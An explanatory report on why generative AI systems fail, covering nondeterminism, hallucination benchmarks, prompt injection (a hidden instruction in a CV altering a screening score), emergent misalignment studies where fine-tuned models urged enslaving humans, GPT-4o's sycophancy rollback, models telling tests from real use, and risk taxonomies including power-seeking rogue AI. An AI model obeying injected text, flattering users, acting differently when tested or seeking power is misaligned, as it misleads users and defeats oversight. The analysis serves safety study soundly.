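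Rounding can make a model give different answers to the same prompt. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in a batch, and its software changes the order of additions to suit the batch size because this is faster. The number of other people using the service can therefore slightly change a token's score. If two tokens are almost tied, this change is enough to swap their ranking, and the rest of the output may then differ because each token depends on the ones before it.

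He argues that the calculations a model uses to generate text give the same result every time if the whole batch is the same. He therefore considers it mostly irrelevant that a processor's many cores may finish in an unpredictable order, which engineers often blame for varying outputs. When he tested his explanation by rewriting the calculations to keep the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

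The fix slows processing. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some optimization. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar test with different software, in which one set of requests produced 18 distinct outputs in 50 trials in normal mode and one in deterministic mode.

A deterministic server makes errors easier to reproduce, but it does not make answers more accurate. If the model assigns the highest probability to the wrong birthday, it will give the same wrong date every time.

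Even with sampling switched off and the order of additions fixed, a model can give different answers to differently worded requests, because a reworded question is a different input and leads to different probabilities. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on concepts that do not exist. The models made something up 33.4% of the time when asked what a concept meant, and 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. The two questions ask for different things, so this isn't a pure test of wording. Still, someone who knows that a concept doesn't exist would not normally explain what it means.

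Hallucination rates varied even more between models than between questions. Google's Gemma 3 hallucinated 73.3% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B 7.3%. Again there is a trade-off, since models that declined to discuss invented concepts also tended to decline more often when the concept was real.

### Failing easy tasks after solving hard ones

A student who can solve a hard algebra problem can usually count, but a language model may not be able to. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls language models' abilities "jagged". Leading systems had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still struggled to count objects in an image, reason about physical space and recover from basic errors in longer tasks.

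A model can miscount letters without containing a bug. The word DEEPSEEK contains one D, but when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds it contains, it answered 2 or 3. Models receive words as tokens rather than individual letters, and a typical model splits this word into D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word one letter at a time and then counted correctly.

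A stronger model can still do worse on some tasks. *HalluWorld* gives results for twelve of its hardest grid-world tests. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.5 hallucinated 17.1% of the time on average, and GPT-5.4-mini 34.1%. Yet the smaller model did better on four of the twelve tests, including one where it hallucinated 12.5% of the time and GPT-5.5 37.5%. On another test, the smaller model hallucinated 92.3% of the time and GPT-5.5 5.7%. The researchers chose these tests because several models did badly on them, so the averages would be too pessimistic for the benchmark as a whole.

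Testers therefore have to test even the tasks that people find easy, because they can't assume that a model that can do the tasks people find hardest will manage the rest.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If a model answers a multiple-choice question 30 times and picks the same wrong option every time, asking again is pointless. If its answers are scattered over all the options, asking several times and combining the results may help. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure how much of a model's error is of each kind. They use a standard formula from statistics:

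Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how far individual answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues divide the variance by the total error and call the result error-incoherence. It ranges from 0, when all the error is consistent, to 1, when all of it is inconsistent.

Suppose a model writes code for a task with a single automated test and passes in 60% of attempts. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, its average score is 0.6 and the target is 1. Bias² is 0.4² = 0.16, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the total error is 0.40. The error-incoherence, which is the share of the error due to variance, is 0.24 / 0.40, or 60%.

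The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of several sizes. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, real software problems, and questions about how an AI should behave in safety-related situations. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question. For the knowledge questions they also varied the examples in the prompt, so the variance comes from both random sampling and some sensitivity to the input.

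Hägele and colleagues found that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty could explain this result, because harder questions take more reasoning. The researchers therefore also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still much less consistent, although their accuracy was similar.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and on easy questions their remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions their errors were less consistent, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal faster than how to pursue it reliably over many steps.

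Averaging helps with inconsistent errors. Combining several of o4-mini's answers to each science question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. Averaging is often impractical for an AI agent that acts in the world, because once it has deleted a file, it can't go back and average over other attempts. Larger reasoning budgets made models' errors slightly more consistent, except for Sonnet 4's, but the effect was much smaller than the natural variation between long and short attempts.

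Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence only partly supports this. Error-incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise while both kinds of error are falling. It also depends on what the researchers record. On the software tasks, they recorded only which tests the code passed, so thirty programs that fail every test for different reasons count as perfectly consistent.

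The tasks also needed a known right answer, since bias is undefined without one. The researchers believe the training objectives for these tasks largely matched what the developers wanted. If a developer rewards the wrong behaviour, the researchers expect the resulting consistent error to dominate as models become more capable, because better training would make the model pursue the wrong objective more reliably.

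## Why are failures of generative systems hard to locate, contain and repair?

The engineers who fixed the bank's loan rule found the wrong operator, changed it and ran their tests again. A company whose chatbot misbehaves may find no faulty line to change. The usual remedy is more training, which can unintentionally alter other behaviour, and tests may not show whether the training worked.

### Instructions and data in one stream

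Prompt injection occurs when a model follows text in its input as an instruction, although the text was included only as data. Suppose a recruiter's software tells a language model to score a candidate's CV against a list of requirements and includes the CV in the prompt. The candidate can hide an instruction to the model in the CV. If the model follows it, the candidate has influenced the score without access to the recruiter's system.

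This example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He wrote it because many security professionals he talked to assumed prompt injection was like SQL injection, an attack on databases that they already knew how to prevent.

SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. Suppose a bank's website asks for a customer's surname and pastes whatever the customer types into an SQL command. An attacker can type a piece of SQL instead of a surname, and the database may run it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the surname separately. The database interprets the command before it handles the surname, so it can only treat the customer's text as a name to look up. According to David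 C, this kind of attack, called SQL injection, peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites.

The remedy works because a database processes commands and data differently. A language model instead receives the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV as tokens in one sequence, and predicts the next token from all of them. A developer can put markers around the CV and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. But the markers and that instruction are also tokens in the sequence, so they make the model less likely to follow instructions in the CV without guaranteeing that it won't. Training a model to prioritize the developer's instructions has the same limitation. Blocking known attack phrases is even less effective, because an attacker can keep rewording the attack.

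David C therefore suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using its privileges for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but language models, he says, are "inherently confusable". He advises developers to assume that the model will sometimes obey the wrong person, and to use ordinary code to limit what it can do. One simple rule is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an assistant could summarize emails from strangers, but could not send money or open private files while doing so.

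The rule makes email assistants less useful, since people want them partly because they can act on emails. But it lets a company contain prompt injection even if it cannot repair the model. David C, an expert, thinks the problem may never go away in models that work as current ones do, but he doesn't claim to have proved it.

### Why retraining is unlike patching

The programmer who patched the loan rule knew that the change would affect only applicants who earn £30,000. A developer who wants to change a chatbot's behaviour usually fine-tunes it, training it further on a smaller set of examples. As with the bank's classifier, this can adjust every weight. But a chatbot uses the same weights to answer questions about tax, cookery and grief, so a side effect can turn up in a conversation unrelated to the new examples. To notice it, the developer has to think of a question that reveals it.

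Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI found an extreme example by accident in research they published in February 2025. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. As they expected, the model then wrote insecure code. But when they asked it to rate its own alignment with human values, it gave itself 40 out of 100, so they began to ask it about other things. Some of its answers to harmless questions were malicious. It wrote that AIs should enslave humans, and it recommended dangerous activities to a bored user.

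The researchers called this emergent misalignment. They use "misalignment" to mean harmful or malicious answers. Google DeepMind uses the word more narrowly, for a system that knowingly acts against its developer's intent.

The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a set of eight questions and 5.9% of the time on a set of 48. The original GPT-4o almost never did. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley's team chose the eight questions after seeing which answers were interesting, but fixed the set of 48 in advance. The lower figure is therefore the better estimate of how often such questions produce a misaligned answer.

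Betley's team also trained other models for comparison. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported the results:

| Fine-tuning examples | Answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no warning to the user | Often misaligned |
| Secure code, in reply to the same requests | Not misaligned |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it for teaching | Not misaligned |
| Compliance with harmful requests ("jailbroken" models) | Less misaligned than after insecure code on several tests |

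The secure-code model showed that fine-tuning on code does not always have this effect. The teaching model learned from the same insecure code without showing the effect, so the code alone could not be responsible either. Only the users' requests were different, which made the assistant's answers helpful instead of deceptive. The comparison with jailbroken models suggested that fine-tuning had not simply removed the model's safety training, because the insecure-code model refused harmful requests much more often than the jailbroken models did.

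### What later researchers found inside the models

Betley's team had found a cause in the training data but had not explained how it worked. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. From 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they selected 1,000 that had become more active after fine-tuning on bad examples, then tested the effect of strengthening each one.

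Wang and colleagues identified ten features that strongly affected misalignment. Strengthening the most important, which they called a "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining, and fine-tuning on harmful answers makes it imitate the worse ones more often. They also produced misalignment by fine-tuning on incorrect advice about health, law and car maintenance. It even appeared when they gave a model no examples of bad answers and only rewarded it for producing them.

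Using this kind of analysis to find a fault is harder than finding one in ordinary code. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis in four smaller models, which gave misaligned answers 17–35% of the time after fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice. In one of them, strengthening a single feature raised the rate to 62%. The features that changed most during fine-tuning were not the ones that affected behaviour most, so an engineer who blamed the biggest change would probably blame the wrong feature. Only 20% of the features selected by hand as likely causes affected behaviour at all.

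In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona explanation. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal representation of each test prompt was from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers. The average rank correlation was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data, where −1 would mean that closer prompts always got more harmful answers.

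The form of the examples also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They also identified the pattern of activity that seemed to cause misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. Removing that pattern from a model trained on bad medical advice made the model more misaligned, whereas it should have reduced misalignment if all such training activated the same pattern.

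These results suggest that a developer could predict some side effects before training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards. The predictions are still rough. Li and colleagues used another AI model to score how harmful the answers were, and its scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.6. A developer would also have to think of the prompts to check.

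Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but when they trained 12 open models on insecure code, they found it consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. It also appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, the model had learned at least 90% of the task before the effect appeared, so they could have avoided it by stopping early. They conclude that it is an avoidable result of training for too long.

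*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fits this finding about size, because alignment fell in all four models it tested, and the two whose size is public both have more than 200 billion weights. Vetter and colleagues' models do not fit it, since they had only 7 to 27 billion weights and all became misaligned, though they were trained on bad medical, legal and security advice instead of insecure code. Small models may therefore become misaligned from bad advice but not from insecure code.

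### Repairs that pass the tests

Emergent misalignment looked easy to reverse at first. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned model on 200 harmless examples, and the misaligned answers disappeared from their tests. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports that models recovered almost at once, but it attributes much of the recovery to a difference in answer length between its two datasets. After that difference was removed, models could be made misaligned and aligned again repeatedly.

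A repaired model can also keep some of the bad behaviour in situations that resemble its training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when they asked the same questions in a format similar to the coding examples.

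Training on harmless examples afterwards worked better than mixing them in. After 10,000 of them, the rate of misaligned answers was close to zero on the standard questions and 0.41% in the coding format. Dubiński and colleagues also retested Betley's teaching examples, which had seemed not to cause misalignment. When the question mentioned a similar teaching purpose, GPT-4.1 models trained on these examples gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

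A developer who tests a fine-tuned model with the standard questions can therefore miss a fault. To find it, the developer has to know what was in the training data and write tests that resemble that data.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

Researchers in these laboratory experiments trained models badly on purpose, but in April 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o worse by accident while trying to improve it for ChatGPT's users. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

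The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong. That night they reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback, and each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and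 that the ratings probably made matters worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It did not identify a single change as the cause, and there may not have been one.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests of ability and behaviour. In an A/B test, which compares versions by giving the new one to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so managers had to weigh a vague impression against good results. They released the update, a decision the company later described as "the wrong call".

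OpenAI had safety tests that could stop a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. It used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch, so it was better prepared for misuse than for malfunction. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to delay a release.

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared OpenAI's explanation to a good report on a service outage, except that the incident was a "personality bug". OpenAI ended the incident much as it would end an outage, by restoring the earlier version. A company that keeps the old weights can do this without understanding what went wrong with the new ones, but it loses the update's improvements. Restoring the old weights also does not fix copies of the new ones that other people have already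 downloaded.

### Why passing a test says less about use

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. At that scale, a test can easily miss a behaviour that affects many people. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in one conversation out of 10,000. A team that checks 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of seeing no harmful answer. If each user has one conversation a week, 50,000 users get a harmful answer every week.

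A larger A/B test would not have caught the sycophancy, because the test measured whether people liked the model, and people did like it. The tests also did not emphasize some of the ways people were using ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote afterwards that it had learned how many users rely on it for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus.

Some models also behave differently when someone is testing them. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. A fraud classifier cannot tell a test payment from a real one, because it receives the same fields for both. The text given to a chatbot in an artificial scenario, however, can contain clues that it is a test. If the model's behaviour depends on those clues, the results may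 not show how it behaves in real use.

This is worse than an ordinary sampling error, because running more tests of the same kind doesn't help if they all contain the same clues. It can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone. Dubiński and colleagues' models also behaved well on standard questions but badly on others, because those others resembled their training data. In either case, developers need to use tests that look more like real use and keep watching the model after release.

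### How errors build up over many steps

Errors have greater consequences when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task through many actions such as searching, editing files and running programs. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and the steps are independent, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is *pⁿ*. For 100 steps at 99% each, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To complete 90% of such tasks without an error, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.9% per step.

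Checking each step and retrying the ones that fail can make failures much rarer. If the check catches every failure and the agent gets one more attempt, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens once in 10,000 steps if the attempts are independent. The next table shows how much this benefit depends on the quality of the check and on whether the second attempt is independent.

| Checking and retrying, at 99% success per attempt | Chance that all 100 steps succeed |
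|---|---|
| No check | 37% |
| Check catches 80% of failures, one retry | 81% |
| Check catches every failure, one retry | 99% |
| Check catches every failure, but half of them recur on every retry | 60% |
| Check catches every failure, but all of them recur on every retry | 37% |

Automated tests can often check code. For a step such as summarizing a contract, the only check may be a second model, which may make the same mistake. Retrying works for the inconsistent errors that Hägele and colleagues measured, but not for consistent ones. Even when a retry fails, a good check lets the agent stop and ask a person instead of building on a mistake. Some steps, such as sending an email, need a check beforehand because a retry cannot undo them.

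The 37% figure is an illustration, not a forecast, because real steps are not independent. If an agent misreads a file at step 10, it may use the wrong number at steps 20 and 50. But if failures cluster in a few runs, more of the other runs succeed. In the extreme case, one run in 100 fails at every step and the other 99 are perfect. The agent then completes 99% of its tasks with the same 99% success rate per step.

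Long tasks also make the original mistake harder to find. If the agent produces a wrong total at step 100, an engineer may have to read the whole log to find the misread file at step 10. Running the task again may not help, because sampling can lead the agent to take different steps and avoid the mistake.

### Three ordinary bugs at Anthropic

A chatbot's answers can get worse for reasons outside the model. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude began to complain that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping bugs in the software and servers that run the models.

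The first bug sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones. From 5 August, it affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread traffic over its servers made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to the model. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong kind of server, later requests in the same conversation were likely to go there too, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

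The second bug was a wrong setting on some servers, which occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Someone who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the answer.

The third bug was in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. To save time, Anthropic's software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and the bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on, so Gray would have called it a Heisenbug.

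Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovered well from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Because each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, the complaints did not point to a single cause. The engineers eventually corrected the routing, reversed the wrong setting and replaced the approximate method with an exact one. They also added a test for unexpected characters in the output.

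### Is the difference from other software overstated?

The Anthropic bugs are good evidence that failures of generative systems are hard to locate. To users, a compiler error looked the same as a worse model. The repair was also slow. Anthropic took a month to deploy a fix for the routing error and about two weeks more to complete it on other companies' platforms, whereas OpenAI restored its old model within five days of beginning the release. Anthropic's engineers could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, and reversed the change there as a precaution.

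Some failures that seem peculiar to generative models also have ordinary remedies. A company can limit the damage from prompt injection with the same access controls it uses elsewhere. If Schreiber and Goldstein are right, developers can often avoid emergent misalignment by saving copies of a model during training and choosing an earlier one. Non-generative systems also have some of the same problems. Retraining a fraud classifier has side effects, and the specification for conventional software can be so vague that nobody can say whether the software has failed.

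But by the end, Anthropic's engineers understood their failure much better than OpenAI's did. They knew that the most probable token should stay in the list, so they could write a short program that triggered the compiler bug and then check that the exact method returned that token. OpenAI's engineers had no exact standard for how agreeable a chatbot should be. They could restore the old version, but they could explain the new one's behavior only by listing changes that might have contributed. Experiments on emergent misalignment have the same weakness on a smaller scale, since researchers know exactly what they trained a model on but still disagree about why it misbehaves and whether they have repaired it.

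The claim is therefore roughly right for containing a failure, which relies mostly on ordinary engineering, but wrong for explaining a failure in a model's learned behaviour and for confirming a repair. An outsider who sees only a bad answer usually can't tell which kind of failure it is. Someone who recorded the complaints about Claude in August 2025 could reasonably have listed the model as the cause, but would have had to correct the entry in September.

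## How do the main causal taxonomies decide where a risk belongs?

Five causal taxonomies published between 2015 and 2025 differ mainly in which fact about a risk they put first. For the August 2025 complaints about Claude, that could be the fact that nobody meant any harm, or that one company could repair the damage by itself.

### Yampolskiy's eight pathways

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, asks how and when an AI system became dangerous. The "when" is either before or after deployment. For the "how", Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, lists three external causes (someone's deliberate act, a mistake, or the system's surroundings) and one internal cause, which is a change the system makes to itself. Two timings and four causes make eight pathways, which he labels a to h. He gives several examples of each, including these:

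| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | a. A tester sabotages the software | b. A hacker reverses the system's goal |
| By mistake | c. Designers give the system a goal that ignores human safety | d. The system misunderstands a spoken command |
| Environment | e. Researchers run a program they found in a radio signal from space | f. A cosmic ray flips a bit in the computer's memory |
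| Independently | g. A system that rewrites itself develops its own goals | h. A self-improving system removes the safety rules it was given |

A reversed goal can belong in b or c, depending on how it was reversed. If a hacker changes a plus sign to a minus in a deployed system designed to cure cancer, the system may maximize cancer cases instead. This belongs in b because the hacker acted on purpose after deployment. If a tired programmer had typed the wrong sign by mistake before release, the system would behave the same way but belong in c. The developer would need better security to prevent the hack and better code review to catch the typing error.

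Yampolskiy considers deliberate design the most important cause, because someone who sets out to build a malevolent system can include every other kind of unsafe part. The harm from such a system is intended, so the common sceptical argument that the feared side effects of AI may never appear does not apply to it.

Yampolskiy's table does not show which risks should take priority. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) points out that Yampolskiy tries to cover every path regardless of how likely or harmful it is, which is why the table includes a separate cell for a program from outer space.

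Risks are harder to sort by timing. Yampolskiy admits that a system can acquire dangerous properties at both stages and that most problems fit several categories. He lists undetected bugs and design mistakes under d because they do their damage after release, although the designers introduced them earlier. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the fault belongs in c and the failure in d. Yampolskiy also puts the swearing that IBM's Watson learned from bad data under h, as the system's independent behavior, though c would fit at least as well. Slattery and colleagues nevertheless used his scheme as the starting point for their own causal taxonomy.

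### Accident, misuse and structure

By 2019 it was common to divide AI risks into misuse and accidents (or malfunctions). In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the system or the system that malfunctioned. They proposed also looking at structure, which is the environment in which people build and use the technology and the incentives they face.

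They tell misuse, accidents and structural risks apart by imagining that one person had acted differently. Misuse becomes less likely if a malicious user loses access or changes their mind, and an accident becomes less likely if an engineer is more careful. A structural risk would stay about the same whichever individual behaved better. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the snow.

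Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables forced governments to decide quickly whether to mobilize, and ruled out partial mobilization. On one prominent interpretation, this helped cause the war, though historians still debate how much. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, so neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes the problem.

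AI could have a similar effect on nuclear weapons. If it helps one country to track another's missiles and submarines, the second country may fear that it could no longer retaliate after an attack. In a crisis it would then be under pressure to escalate first, even if it only wanted to defend itself, and the fighting that followed might not involve any AI.

Structural causes can also contribute to what looks like an ordinary accident. One of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in 2018 after engineers had switched off its emergency brake. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed the vision system. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing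 their unit.

This crash was an accident in the sense that one engineer could have prevented it by insisting on leaving the brake on. But the risk of similar crashes looks structural, because the next engineer would have faced the same pressure and replacing one person might have done little to reduce it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't have to choose between these classifications, because they offer structure as a perspective to use alongside the other two. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that builds on their article, warns that a separate category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries.

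### Krueger's objection

Four years later, the two-way split was still common enough that the AI researcher David Krueger objected to it in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). He was writing about existential risk, which includes human extinction. He thinks most of this risk is structural, like climate change, because companies will deploy AI recklessly if other people bear much of the harm.

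Krueger argues that neither "accident" nor "misuse" fits a disaster of this kind. Calling it an accident makes it sound unpredictable and excuses developers who should have known better, while calling it misuse suggests that they wanted it to happen. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, he writes, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it in return for a large personal benefit. He later clarified that he objects less to the two words than to treating them as the only options.

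Several readers disputed Krueger's view of the word "accident". Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, since it suggests that no particular person or organization was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still worried that people who don't think about structure will conclude that developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

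Steven Byrnes, another commenter, wanted to keep a distinction between an AI that does what its designers intended and one that does not. He said newcomers tend to assume that every warning about extinction is about villains, however often he tells them otherwise. But he agreed that some risks are neither accidents nor misuse. If two countries each tell an AI to win a war and everyone dies in the crossfire, both systems have done what their side wanted, and neither side has to be a villain. Krueger replied that even Byrnes's distinction was shaky here, because it would be odd to say the designers intended the result.

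A structural category covers Byrnes's war and companies that cut corners because their rivals do. It works less well for a single company that knowingly takes a serious risk for profit. This is not misuse, because nobody at the company wants the harm, and it is not structural, because the company could have prevented the harm alone. The remaining category is "accident", a term Krueger thinks is too lenient.

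### Four sources of catastrophe

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, divide the causes of large disasters into intentional, environmental or structural, accidental, and internal. They give each a plainer name and suggest remedies:

| Category | Type of cause | Example | Some suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Terrorists use AI to help make a pathogen | Limit access to the most dangerous models, improve biosecurity |
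| AI race | Environmental or structural | Armies automate weapons to keep up with rivals | Safety regulation, international coordination |
| Organizational risks | Accidental | A company accidentally leaks a dangerous model | Audits, several layers of defence, better information security |
| Rogue AIs | Internal | A system seeks power in order to reach its goal | Research on control, keeping AI out of the riskiest uses |

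One of their examples closely resembles Yampolskiy's reversed goal. In 2022, researchers changed a drug-design system to reward toxicity, which it normally penalized. Within six hours it generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. If an attacker did the same, the cause would clearly be intentional, because the system would be doing what its user wanted.

Similar names can refer to different causes, though. Yampolskiy's "environment" includes cosmic rays, which can flip a bit in hardware, while the "environmental" causes of Hendrycks and colleagues are competitive pressures, such as those in an arms race. Merging the two schemes by label would put both in the same category.

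Hendrycks and colleagues also divide what Zwetsloot and Dafoe called accidents. They class a laboratory's carelessness as an organizational risk and a system's pursuit of the wrong goal as rogue AI, because the two need different remedies. They argue that laws, audits and better management can do much about the three categories other than rogue AI, but that controlling a very capable AI is a problem with the technology itself, so more of the work has to be technical.

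Some cases still fit two categories. Criminals who steal a model act intentionally, but Hendrycks and colleagues list theft under organizational risks, where the remedy is better security at the company. In their discussion of rogue AIs, they also mention that someone might build a power-seeking system out of malice.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) keeps competition and carelessness out of its main categories. It sorts risks by three causes (misuse, misalignment and systemic risk) and grades severity separately. It discusses race dynamics, accidents and indifference in their own section.

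### A decision tree about the creators

In *TASRA* (2023), Critch and Russell, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted a scheme that could not leave anything out. They borrowed a method from safety engineers, who list the possible causes of a failure by drawing a tree of questions. If each question has only two answers, every case must fall under one of the tree's branches.

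Their tree begins with large-scale harm to society, and its first question is about the people who created the technology. The search continues to the next question only if the answer is yes.

| Question | Type of risk if the answer is no | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility | Trading programs from many companies interact and crash the stock market |
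| Did the creators expect a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected | Half of young adults adopt a free advice chatbot, and groups of friends quit their jobs together |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected | A popular email assistant teaches people to distrust each other |
| Did they intend the AI to harm anyone? | 4. Wilful indifference | A company ignores signs that its profitable product harms users |
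| Were they acting for a state? | 5. Criminal weaponization | Criminals adapt a delivery drone to carry explosives |

If the answer to the last question is yes, the risk is type 6, state weaponization.

The email assistant comes from one of their fictional stories. A company with over a billion users releases a feature that drafts replies and privately explains to the user why each draft is a good idea. When Julia invites the user to a party, the assistant suggests arriving late and advises against mentioning an earlier appointment with Kevin, because she might be jealous. The assistant learns from which drafts people send, and people send more drafts when the explanations make them nervous. Over several years, it teaches a large part of the population to keep secrets and fear giving offence.

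The answer to the first question is yes, because one company created the assistant. The second answer is also yes, because the company expected a feature for its huge user base to have a major impact. The third answer is no, because the company did not expect a substantial risk. Nobody designed the harmful behaviour, and the company later wished it had asked users how they felt about their email. The case is therefore type 3.

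Now suppose employees notice the pattern in the second year and the company keeps the feature because it is profitable. The third answer changes to yes. The company still doesn't intend to harm anyone, so the fourth answer is no and the case becomes type 4. The assistant behaves as before, but the remedy is different. A company that doesn't know about the harm needs to measure whether its users benefit, as well as how much they use the product. A company that knows and carries on needs outside pressure, such as regulation or an audit. Even an audit may fail if nobody can understand the system, as happens in another of Critch and Russell's stories.

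Type 4 includes companies that Krueger's critics would call careless but he would judge more harshly. It excludes developers who should have known about a risk but did not, though Krueger blames them too. They would be in type 3, along with developers who made an honest mistake.

It can also be hard to say what a company expected, and the tree requires a yes or no answer even where the evidence may only support "somewhat". For example, some testers' unease about the sycophantic GPT-4o was a warning to OpenAI, but receiving that warning is well short of expecting a substantial risk to society.

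Critch and Russell think a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions. They concede that covering every case is not enough. Dividing all risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number, for example, would cover every case without teaching anything.

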